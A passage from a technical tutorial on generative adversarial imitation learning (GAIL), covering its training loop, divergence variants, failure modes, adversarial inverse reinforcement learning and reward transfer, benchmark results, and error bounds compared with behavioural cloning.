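Differentiating the divergence with respect to d_π(s,a) gives log D*(s,a), so a small enough policy step that lowers the expected cost also lowers the divergence. This isn't guaranteed for large steps. If these costs stayed fixed, the best policy would always choose the first action, and its divergence from the expert would be 0.15, more than at the start. The costs therefore have to change along with the policy. When the probability of the first action reaches 0.9, the new optimal costs are −0.64 for the first action and −1.10 for the second,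 so the policy can lower its expected cost by choosing the first action less often. At 0.8, both costs are −0.69 and neither action is favored.

### The training loop

In a large environment nobody can compute D* from the visits, so a neural network with weights w approximates it, and a second network with weights θ represents the policy. Starting from random weights and a set of expert trajectories, GAIL repeats the following steps:

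1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust w by one gradient step that increases the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's pairs.
3. Use the updated discriminator to attach the cost log D(s,a) to every pair the learner visited. For each pair, estimate Q(s,a), the discounted total of these costs from that point on.
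4. Adjust θ by one limited step that makes actions with a low Q more likely and actions with a high Q less likely.

The direction of the step in line 4 comes from the gradient

E[ ∇ log π(a|s) Q(s,a) ] − β∇H(π)

which is estimated from the trajectories of line 1. The limit comes from *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that keeps the new action probabilities close to the old ones, as measured by the KL divergence averaged over the sampled states. Many later implementations, including the one by Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) instead. PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band around 1.

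Ho and Ermon prove that the gradient of the entropy term has the same form as the gradient for an ordinary cost, so the term can be included just by adding β log π(a|s) to log D(s,a), with π in the added term held at its current value. They used the entropy term on only one of their nine tasks, a simulated reaching arm, and set β to zero on the others.

Lines 2 and 4 each take a single step, which avoids the computationally intensive inner loop of older methods, but GAIL still needs a lot of experience. On the larger tasks, Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 state-action pairs per round, and they trained a simulated humanoid for 1,500 rounds, or 75 million pairs.

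### Why the policy needs reinforcement learning

A network that generates images can learn directly from the discriminator. Each pixel is a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so the chain rule gives the effect of every weight on the discriminator's output. In GAIL, the discriminator's input includes the state, which depends on the policy's earlier actions through the environment. The learner can run the environment but has no formula to differentiate. Even a simulator with known equations may have no useful derivative, for example when a foot hits the ground. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) train walking robots and give this lack of a usable derivative as the reason for turning a divergence between visits into a reward for each step.

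The policy gradient avoids the problem because it needs only the derivative of the policy's own action probabilities. The environment affects the gradient through the sampled values of Q, which also reflect later steps that the discriminator's output for a single state-action pair does not.

The coin-tossing driver from the earlier example shows why later costs matter. In the centre of the lane, the optimal discriminator gives steering a cost of −1.10 and glancing away a cost of −0.51, a gap of 0.59. But glancing away also leads to the edge of the lane, where the coin-tosser spends more time than the expert and costs are higher. Counting later costs widens the gap to 0.92 in the centre, and from 0.34 to 0.67 at the edge. A learner that considered only immediate costs would underestimate the advantage of steering by about a third in the centre and by half at the edge.

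### Other losses and other divergences

Nothing in the derivation depends on the log-loss in particular. Ho and Ermon prove that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss φ yields a regulariser of the same kind, with

g(x) = −x + φ(−φ⁻¹(−x))

and a conjugate equal to minus the lowest loss that any classifier can reach. The logistic loss φ(x) = log(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives back GAIL. The exponential loss φ(x) = e⁻ˣ gives −2 Σ √(d_π d_E), which is, up to a constant, another standard measure of difference, the squared Hellinger distance.

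Both belong to the family of *f-divergences*, which compare two sets of visits through their ratio u = d_π/d_E:

Σₛ,ₐ d_E(s,a) f(u(s,a)), with f convex and f(1) = 0

The derivative with respect to d_π(s,a) is f′(u), which is the cost the policy should minimise. A discriminator trained with the log-loss is enough to estimate this cost, since u = D/(1 − D) at the optimum. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, derives GAIL and several other algorithms this way by changing f. The table gives the costs for the main cases listed by Chirra and colleagues, omitting constants that do not affect the policy. It also calculates each cost for the one-state example, where u is 0.625 for the first action and 2.5 for the second.

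| Divergence | Cost | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon (GAIL) | log D | −0.96 | −0.34 |
| KL(d_π, d_E) | log u | −0.47 | 0.92 |
| KL(d_E, d_π) | −1/u | −1.60 | −0.40 |
| Squared Hellinger | −1/√u | −1.26 | −0.63 |
| Pearson χ² | 2(u − 1) | −0.75 | 3.00 |
| Total variation | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

All six costs favour the first action, but they emphasise different things. For behaviour the expert never shows, u is infinite. The Pearson cost and log u then grow without limit, whereas GAIL's cost stops at zero. Where the expert often goes and the learner hardly ever does, −1/u becomes hugely negative, while GAIL's cost falls only logarithmically. Such extreme values are hard to learn from. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) found in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* that minimising f-divergences through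 reinforcement learning is prone to numerical instability.

The sign of the cost also matters when runs can end early. GAIL's cost is always negative, so each further step lowers the total, which encourages the policy to prolong the run. With log u, a learner that does worse than the expert collects mostly positive costs and can limit them by ending the run. Chirra and colleagues compared the two on simulated robots, with runs fixed at 1,000 steps, and on small arcade games, where run length was not fixed. The version with log u, which is the basis of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), did slightly better than GAIL on the robots but poorly on the games. They suspect that early endings caused the poor results.

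Another variant, FAIRL, shows that the derivative is essential. It is meant to minimize KL(d_E, d_π), but it uses the summand itself, −(log u)/u, as the cost, as if the ratio did not depend on the policy. In the one-state example, this cost is 0.75 for the first action and −0.37 for the second, so the policy would move away from the expert. FAIRL did badly in both groups of tasks. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to its unbounded exponential term, but the reversed sign could also have contributed.

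*f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence from the demonstrations instead of having f chosen by hand. Chirra and colleagues dropped the requirement that the reward come from a divergence. They had a language model propose and recombine reward functions, and tested 200 of them on one arcade game. The best one brought the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did and raised its normalised score by 12.5%. They attribute the gain to how little reward the function gives nearly random behaviour. At u = e², about 7.4, it gives 0.002 per step, compared with 0.13 for GAIL. Training with the new function has no guarantee of convergence, and on the arcade games it beat GAIL with only three of the five discriminator regularisation methods they tried.

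### Limiting the discriminator's slope

All f-divergences compare visits one state-action pair at a time and ignore the distance between pairs. Suppose the expert always holds the steering wheel at 0 degrees, while the learner holds it at 5 degrees at first and later at 1 degree. A classifier can separate them perfectly in both cases, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at 1.39, its maximum for visits that sum to 1, even though the learner has come much closer to the expert. In practice, random policies and smooth networks leave some overlap and some signal, but the problem remains when the two sets of visits barely overlap.

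The *Wasserstein distance* does reflect the improvement, falling from 5 to 1. It is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It also fits the framework of cost regularisers. The regulariser allows only cost functions whose slope is at most 1, meaning that the costs of two pairs never differ by more than the distance between them. As with feature-based costs, the conjugate is then the learner's largest extra cost under any allowed function. When visits are scaled to sum to 1, this maximum equals the Wasserstein distance, by a classical duality theorem. In the steering example, the cost function c(a) = |a| attains it. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) proves the link to apprenticeship learning and gives a softer regulariser with the same effect. Its penalty on a cost function is the most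 that the learner's extra cost could exceed the Wasserstein distance, over all possible occupancy measures. The penalty is zero if the slope is at most 1.

The training loop hardly changes. The discriminator's output is now the cost itself and can take any value, and line 2 of the algorithm increases its average over the learner's pairs minus its average over the expert's. The difficult part is keeping the neural network's slope below 1. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes two common methods. Clipping the weights to a fixed range limits the slope only loosely, and the limit depends on the range. A *gradient penalty* adds a term to the loss that grows as the slope moves away from 1 at points on the lines between learner and expert samples. For image generators, it gave steadier training and better results than clipping.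 Xiao and colleagues instead compare each learner pair x with each expert pair y and penalise the square of the amount by which c(x) − c(y) exceeds the distance between x and y.

With the last method, a single demonstration of about 50 steps was enough to approach the expert's performance on their tasks. But the approach requires someone to choose the distance, and measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians changes which errors count as large. The costs also have no fixed scale. According to *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), they often fluctuate during training and can destabilise it unless the algorithm rescales them. Many users therefore keep the log-loss and add only the gradient penalty, as Chirra and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do.

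### Where training breaks down

The discriminator can become too accurate. If it gives 0.99 to one of the learner's actions and 0.999 to another, their costs are −0.010 and −0.001, and errors in estimating Q can easily hide the difference. Xiao and colleagues observed this saturation on a simulated humanoid when GAIL had few demonstrations.

More data does not help if the discriminator can tell the expert data from the policy's behaviour by a difference unrelated to the task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of robots that learn from recordings of human movement. Transferring a human's motion to a robot's body can leave feet that slide or sink into the floor and joints that exceed their motors' limits. A discriminator can identify the recordings by these flaws, so no physically possible behaviour could pass as expert data. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to follow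 the recordings in a simulator and used its motions as the expert data. In simulation, the discriminator's outputs for the imitating policy and the second policy then converged without saturating early. Randomness in both policies' actions also helped, though too much noise made the reward less informative.

Holding the discriminator back can produce the opposite fault. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a tabletop game in which two players use magnets to move pegs and hit a ball. They froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 0.75. Training was stable, but the agent played poorly and mostly drifted to the centre. The discriminator had correctly learned that experts stay close to the ball, but when the researchers varied only that distance, its output moved between 0.48 and 0.50 in the convention used here, a difference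 in cost of less than 0.05. They do not treat this as a basic limit of GAIL, because the learner could issue commands five times as fast as the expert's and did so almost constantly. The discriminator may therefore have relied on speed alone.

A well-behaved discriminator also doesn't guarantee a good policy. *TAD* (2026) applies adversarial training to robot policies that take images and instructions as input. Four changes together reduced saturation and brought the discriminator's accuracy to about 0.78, but the policy's success rate stayed at 26.2%, close to what supervised training had already achieved. A policy trained with random noise as its reward briefly reached 42% in sampled runs, so a method's peak success rate can be misleading.

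The policy gradient is also noisy, because Q sums many random terms along a run and the discriminator that supplies them is an imperfect estimate that changes every round. For this reason, Ho and Ermon limit each policy step, use many samples per round, and train an additional network to predict average future costs, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimates. Smaller steps and larger samples make training steadier but require more experience.

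Even without noise, the two networks can oscillate as each adjusts to the other, as when the policy overshoots to 0.9 in the one-state example. A discriminator trained only on the latest samples can also get worse at classifying earlier ones. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which uses a discriminator to train language models on human-written examples, counters this by mixing old samples with new ones. It also trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps so that the early rewards carry some information.

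Chirra and colleagues note that the loop converges to the expert's visits if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. But in *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) model the two updates as differential equations and find that the state in which the policy equals the expert's and D is one half everywhere is a resting point only if the entropy weight β is zero. Otherwise, the entropy credit keeps pulling the policy towards randomness. In the one-state example, β = 0.1 moves the first action's resting probability from 0.80 to 0.76, while β = 0.001, which Ho and Ermon tried on the reaching arm, moves it by less than 0.001. Entropy therefore cannot explain oscillations in runs without an entropy term. Luo and colleagues add correction terms from control theory, one of which pulls the discriminator's output towards one half. They prove that training then settles at the expert's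 policy if it starts close enough, though only for a simplified one-step problem. On five simulated robot tasks with four demonstrations each, the corrected version learned faster and oscillated less.

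## Why GAIL does not recover a reward

GAIL trains its policy on the cost log D, but in general this cost does not describe what the expert wants. It measures how the learner differs from the expert, and that difference disappears as training succeeds. A cost that did describe what the expert wants would be useful after training. For example, a robot with a damaged leg cannot repeat the expert's movements, but it could search for new ones that score well under such a cost.

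### A cost relative to the learner

The optimal D is the learner's share of the learner's and expert's combined visits to a state-action pair. So log D, which the learner minimizes, is high for pairs the learner visits more often than the expert does and low for pairs it visits less often. In the one-state example, log D is lower for the first action than for the second when the learner chooses the first half the time, but higher when the learner chooses it nine times out of ten, although the expert and the task are the same in both cases.

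Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function", good for choosing the next policy step. According to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), an ideal reward is smooth and stays the same throughout training, while the discriminator's output keeps changing and has high variance.

### What is left at convergence

Without an entropy bonus, if the learner matches the expert exactly, D is one half and the cost is −0.69 wherever they go. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. If runs have a fixed length, a constant cost gives every policy the same total, so a new agent has nothing to learn from. For state-action pairs that neither the learner nor the expert visits, the optimal D is 0/0 and the network's output is arbitrary,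 and a new agent in a changed environment may well reach such pairs.

Proposition 3.2 leads to the same conclusion. A constant cost makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and −0.69 is the value that GAIL's regulariser penalises least. With β = 0, the inverse problem therefore returns this constant wherever the expert visits.

When β is positive, however, the entropy credit keeps the learner slightly more random than the expert, and the remaining mismatch leaves a difference in cost between actions that balances the credit. By the saddle-point argument, log D is then the cost that inverse reinforcement learning would return under GAIL's regulariser. In the one-state example with β = 0.1, the learner settles at a probability of 0.76 for the first action, and the two actions have costs of −0.72 and −0.60. A new agent trained on these frozen costs with the same β also settles at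 0.76.

| β | Learner's probability of the first action | Difference between the two costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

A larger β makes the learned cost clearer but the policy a worse copy of the expert. At β = 0.001, one of the values Ho and Ermon tried, discriminator errors would easily hide the difference.

### Many costs explain the same behaviour

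With a constant regulariser, inverse reinforcement learning returns the Lagrange multipliers of exact matching as costs, and these do not become equal across actions when the match is exact. For the toy driver at β = 1, one set of multipliers was 0.29 for steering and 1.39 for glancing away. A new agent could learn from these costs, but other costs also fit.

*Reward shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of every step, where Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum over a run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected total cost therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. The table applies this to the toy driver, with Φ equal to 0 in the centre of the lane and −1.37 at the edge.

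| State and action | Original cost | Shaping term | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, steer | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Centre, glance away | 1.39 | −1.10 | 0.29 |
| Edge, steer | 0.29 | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| Edge, glance away | 1.39 | 0.27 | 1.66 |

The original cost depends only on the action and penalises glancing away, while the new one depends only on the position and penalises being at the edge. Both lead to the same driving on this road, so we cannot tell which is right from any amount of data collected there. If the car had a lane-keeping system that returned it to the centre whatever the driver did, a driver with the original cost would still steer with probability 0.75, but one with the new cost would have no reason to prefer steering and would do so half the time.

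Many reward functions can explain the same policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that for any choice of state values, meaning the expected return from each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy, so the reward has one free number per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards for behaviour that never occurs can also be chosen freely.

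### The bias towards long episodes

GAIL's theory assumes that runs never end, so every policy's visits add up to the same total. In practice many runs do end, for example when a robot falls or reaches its goal, and implementations usually stop counting visits there. This implicitly sets all later costs to zero. Since the costs during the run are negative, the policy can lower its total cost by delaying the end.

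*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect in an environment with two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B to the goal. Suppose the learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The optimal discriminator gives a cost of −0.69 to each step from A to B, −1.10 to the step into the goal and 0 to the step back to A. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is −1.78 for the expert's route and −2.44 for the detour, so training favours the detour because its cost is lower.

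Their correction adds an end state that a run enters when it finishes and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a cost for it as it does for any other state. If the example counts visits to the end state, the step from A to B has a cost of −0.41, and the step into the goal and every later step have a cost of −0.70. The total cost is then −70.0 for the expert's route and −69.0 for the detour.

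The bias can also inflate GAIL's scores. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose runs end when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at one half instead of training it. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. The constant cost was enough for it to learn to stay upright, so a good score on such a task is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything. On a simulated arm that had to finish quickly, the uncorrected cost failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method soon learned to imitate them. The alternative cost −log(1 − D) is always positive and has the opposite bias, towards ending runs early.

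### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps GAIL's training loop but gives the discriminator a fixed structure. Written in terms of costs, it is

D(s,a,s′) = π(a|s) / [ π(a|s) + exp(−f(s,a,s′)) ]

where π is the current policy and f is a cost computed by a neural network. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f + log π(a|s), so it minimises f with an entropy weight of 1. When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half everywhere. But this now requires exp(−f) = π_E(a|s), so f = −log π_E(a|s). The discriminator goes flat and f does not, because the formula already contains the policy's own probabilities.

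For the toy driver, this f is the cost of 0.29 for steering and 1.39 for glancing away. Fu and colleagues call such a cost "entangled" with the training environment, since it favours the actions that were best there. They therefore split f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g depends only on the state, and h absorbs the shaping, so g alone is the reusable cost after training. In the toy example, g is 0.29 in the centre and 1.66 at the edge, up to a constant, and h is 1.37 higher at the edge because the future cost from there is higher.

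Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true cost up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true cost depends only on the state, and the environment satisfies a *decomposability condition*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition requires every pair of states to be linked. The toy road meets it because the centre can lead to both positions. But if glancing away is itself part of the driver's true cost, g is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the demonstrations.

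Links between states that arise by chance are not enough to recover the reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a state that leads to itself or to either of two dead ends with equal probability. All three states are linked, but if the action does not affect which one comes next, the expert's choices carry no information about the states' costs. The paper replaces the condition with one on the rank of the transition matrix, but its proof sets the error in the recovered reward to zero in the step meant to show that the error is constant.

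Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated tasks. In a maze, a wall blocked one side during training and the other side afterwards. In the other task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, cost of the state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, cost of state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
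| GAIL, original policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only cost worked nearly as well as the true reward. It also got the damaged ant to crawl forward, though with less than half the score reached with the true reward. The state-action cost led agents back along the old, blocked path. Fu and colleagues reused GAIL's policy rather than training a new agent on its discriminator, so their comparison with GAIL shows only that a reused policy transfers badly.

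### Do adversarial rewards transfer?

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) trained new agents on GAIL's reward. They generated environments with 20 states and five actions that shared a reward but differed in transition probabilities. Each method received 100 expert trajectories, from either one environment or a set of ten. The ten environments differed from one another by similar amounts in one test and by varying amounts in the other. For every method except behavioural cloning, which kept its single policy, Villin and colleagues then optimised a new policy for each of 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the largest shortfall from the expert, multiplied by 100.

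| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, ten environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, most informative of the ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |

GAIL's reward transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from one environment also did worse than copying, so reward ambiguity affects non-adversarial methods too. Varied demonstrations reduce this ambiguity. For example, watching the toy driver in the car with lane-keeping would show which of the two costs was right. It is harder to establish how much variety is enough. Earlier work guaranteed transfer from two suitably different environments, but *Towards the Transferability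 of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this guarantee needs full knowledge of the expert's policy and fails when only demonstrations are available.

Evidence that AIRL's rewards transfer is mixed. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) cite several studies that found poor transfer, which they attribute to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL. They recommend PPO for learning the reward and soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, for training the new policy. They also argue that most large environments permit transfer, but they model the transition probabilities as random, so that almost any state can lead to any other, unlike in a maze, where each position leads only to its neighbours. More recent methods such as *ConTraIRL*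 (2026) try to separate goals from dynamics so that rewards carry over to new combinations of the two.

When the environment stays the same, a frozen discriminator can be more useful than the theory of exact matching suggests, because real training does not reach an exact match. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 Arctic ship voyages, froze them and trained new agents to reach destinations not used in training. Agents trained on GAIL's discriminator arrived in 62% of runs, compared with 9% for random moves, 81% for AIRL's state-only reward and 59% for an AIRL variant without that structure.

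However, agents that reached the goal did not necessarily sail like the expert. Routes computed from the unstructured variant's reward were 12 to 14 times too long. A linear reward gave the most realistic routes, but new agents trained on it learned to loiter in high-reward areas, and their arrival rate fell to 18%. Predicting an agent's behaviour from a learned reward therefore requires testing the reward in several ways. GAIL provides even less to inspect, because its discriminator describes only the remaining differences between the agent and the expert.

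GAIL saves little computation by not recovering a reward, since AIRL uses the same training loop. On four standard control tasks without transfer, Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference in performance between GAIL and AIRL with a state-action cost. But GAIL does not need to assume that the cost depends on the state alone. That assumption can hurt imitation. On a simulated running robot, it cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892, while GAIL scored 1,643. GAIL's policy is enough if the agent will act in the same environment as the expert. If the dynamics will change, it is safer to learn a reward from demonstrations in several environments than to use a discriminator trained in one.

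## How well GAIL imitates, and how much data it needs

Ho and Ermon judged GAIL by how well its policies perform the expert's task in the expert's own environment. Their 2016 benchmark had three small, classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and six tasks with simulated robots, from a two-jointed arm to a humanoid with 376 observed quantities. Each task had a known cost function, which Ho and Ermon used to train an expert by reinforcement learning and to score the learners. They withheld this function from the learners. The demonstrations were sparse, with about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory.

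The experiments compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two other methods. Those two both used the earlier algorithm by Ho, Gupta and Ermon, with costs built from features. One, called "feature matching" in the table, used Abbeel and Ng's limits on the weights, and the other, called "worst feature", used Syed and Schapire's. All the policies were neural networks of the same size. The table gives average scores on the robots, and higher is better.

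| Task (demonstrations) | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Worst feature | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah (25) | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Hopper (4) | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker (4) | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant (4) | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
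| Humanoid (240) | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, behavioral cloning from 4 demonstrations scored worse than random actions, which score −282. Even with 25 demonstrations, it scored lower than the GAIL policy trained on 4. The feature-based methods did well on Hopper but far worse than random on Ant, perhaps because no cost function they allow explains how the expert walks. On every task except Reacher, the simulated arm, GAIL scored at least 70% of the way from the random score to the expert's, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

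Behavioral cloning scored higher than GAIL on Reacher. With 4 demonstrations, cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL scored −67.2, which is worse than the −43.2 scored by random actions. An entropy weight of 0.001 raised GAIL's score to −32.4. With 18 demonstrations, cloning reached −4.8 and the best version of GAIL −5.0, both close to the expert's −4.1. Runs on this task last only 50 steps, which may leave too little time for a clone's errors to compound.

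These numbers are uncertain, partly because each score for the larger robots comes from a single trained policy, tested on 50 runs. Cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18, so chance probably explains some of the differences between methods. GAIL's bias toward long runs may also have helped it on robots whose runs end when they fall, as Kostrikov and colleagues found for Hopper. HalfCheetah's runs have a fixed length, so its result is better evidence. Some policies also varied widely from run to run. GAIL's Walker policy from 4 demonstrations averaged 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848, compared with a standard deviation of 66 for the worst-feature method.

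### Few demonstrations, much practice

The 4 demonstrations for HalfCheetah contain about 200 state-action pairs. GAIL also used 25 million pairs of its own experience, collected in 500 rounds of 50,000. For the humanoid, it used about 4,000 recorded pairs and 75 million of its own. Ho and Ermon note that TRPO needed a comparable amount of experience to train the experts from the true cost. GAIL therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed and avoids the work of writing a cost function, but it does not reduce the amount of practice. That matters little in a fast simulator, but a physical robot taking 50 steps a second would need almost six days without a break to take 25 million steps.

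Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning significantly. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested this idea and more than 50 other design choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training over 500,000 agents. They drew most settings at random, so that each choice was tried with many combinations of the others. They used five of the simulated robots and three tasks for a five-fingered hand. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept every 20th state-action pair.

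Starting from a cloned policy helped very little. The policy began well but usually soon got worse, because the discriminator and the network that predicts future rewards still had random weights and pushed it in arbitrary directions. Reusing old experience helped much more. Three reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from stored runs all needed far less practice than PPO, which learns almost entirely from fresh runs.

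Some implementation details mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Rescaling the observations to a common range often changed the score more than switching the cost formula or the reinforcement learning method, and it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On the four easiest robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant), the discriminator needed no regularisation if it learned slowly enough. The best learning rate for an unregularised discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Regularisation did help on the humanoid and the hand tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, worked best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two standard tools of supervised learning, came close. Because the other four robots are easy, success on them is weak evidence of which version of adversarial imitation is best.

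### Human demonstrations

In most of these experiments, as in those of 2016, the experts are themselves trained networks. For two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, Orsini and colleagues also had recordings of people. AIRL's cost log u worked best with artificial experts, but GAIL's log D did better with human ones. Here u is the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. With human data, smaller discriminators and stronger regularisation also worked better, as did leaving the expert's actions out of the discriminator's input.

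People sometimes pause to think, so their next action may depend on more than the current state. The human demonstrators also took as long as they liked, while the agent always had 200 steps. The agent may therefore be unable to match them exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's cost tolerates this mismatch better because the Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit, unlike the divergence behind log u. Two tasks can't settle the explanation, but they do show that a ranking obtained with artificial experts may not hold for human ones.

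### How error grows with the length of a run

Theory offers a reason why practice might beat cloning. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the difference in expected total reward between learner and expert, with rewards between 0 and r_max per step:

cloning: √(ε/2) · r_max · [1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)²]

GAIL: √(2ε) · r_max / (1 − γ)

For cloning, ε is the average KL divergence between the expert's and the clone's action probabilities in the states the expert visits. For GAIL, it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's visits and the GAIL policy's visits, each scaled to sum to 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of a run. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0002, the bound for cloning is 100 r_max, the most any policy can lose, while the bound for GAIL is 2 r_max. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* finds that the square in the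 cloning bound is unavoidable in the worst case.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because supervised learning can make the first ε small directly, while the second ε is small only if the learner already behaves like the expert over whole runs, which is GAIL's goal.

A fairer comparison gives both learners the same number N of demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* makes this comparison for a deterministic expert, |S| states and runs of T steps. Without information about the environment, the best guarantee for the loss is on the order of |S|T²/N. A learner given the transition probabilities can reduce it to the smaller of |S|T^(3/2)/N and T√(|S|/N). It copies the expert in states covered by the demonstrations and matches the expert's visit frequencies only in the remaining states. With 100 states and 100 steps, and ignoring constant factors, a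 loss of 10 requires about 100,000 demonstrations without the transition probabilities and 10,000 with them. GAIL is not given these probabilities, but it can get much of the same information by running a simulator millions of times.

Foster and colleagues, whose defence of cloning depends on the logarithmic loss and a policy that uses one rule at every step, get rid of the square by comparing whole runs. Consider the probability that the clone and a deterministic expert disagree at least once during a run. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. Errors measured on the expert's path therefore carry over to the clone's own path without growing. A run that contains a disagreement loses at most R, the range of the total reward. If the expert is one of |Π| candidate policies, the loss after n demonstrations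 is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations reduce this bound to a tenth of R, however long the runs are. If the expert acts randomly, the loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their rates for every class of policies, even if it can question the expert during training, though interaction can still help with particular classes.

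### When a reward is easier to learn than a policy

Adversarial imitation can have an advantage over cloning for reasons other than run length. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) shows that the number of demonstrations its method needs grows with the complexity of the possible rewards, whereas for cloning it grows with the complexity of the possible policies. If only one reward is possible, the learner needs no demonstrations, because the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning.

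In Li and colleagues' experiments on the Walker robot, halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110. Cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer lowered it to 705. They take this as support for the claim that rewards are simpler than policies, but the support is indirect, since a wide network may also be easier to train.

Cloning works better when the expert is deterministic and the environment is random. Suppose the expert always steers straight, and gusts push the car left or right with equal probability. Ten recordings might contain seven gusts to the left and three to the right. A clone learns to steer straight. A learner that matches visits treats the seven-to-three split as part of the expert's behaviour, and may change its steering to reproduce it. In such an environment, Li and colleagues' method needs four times as many demonstrations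 to halve its error, while cloning needs twice as many.

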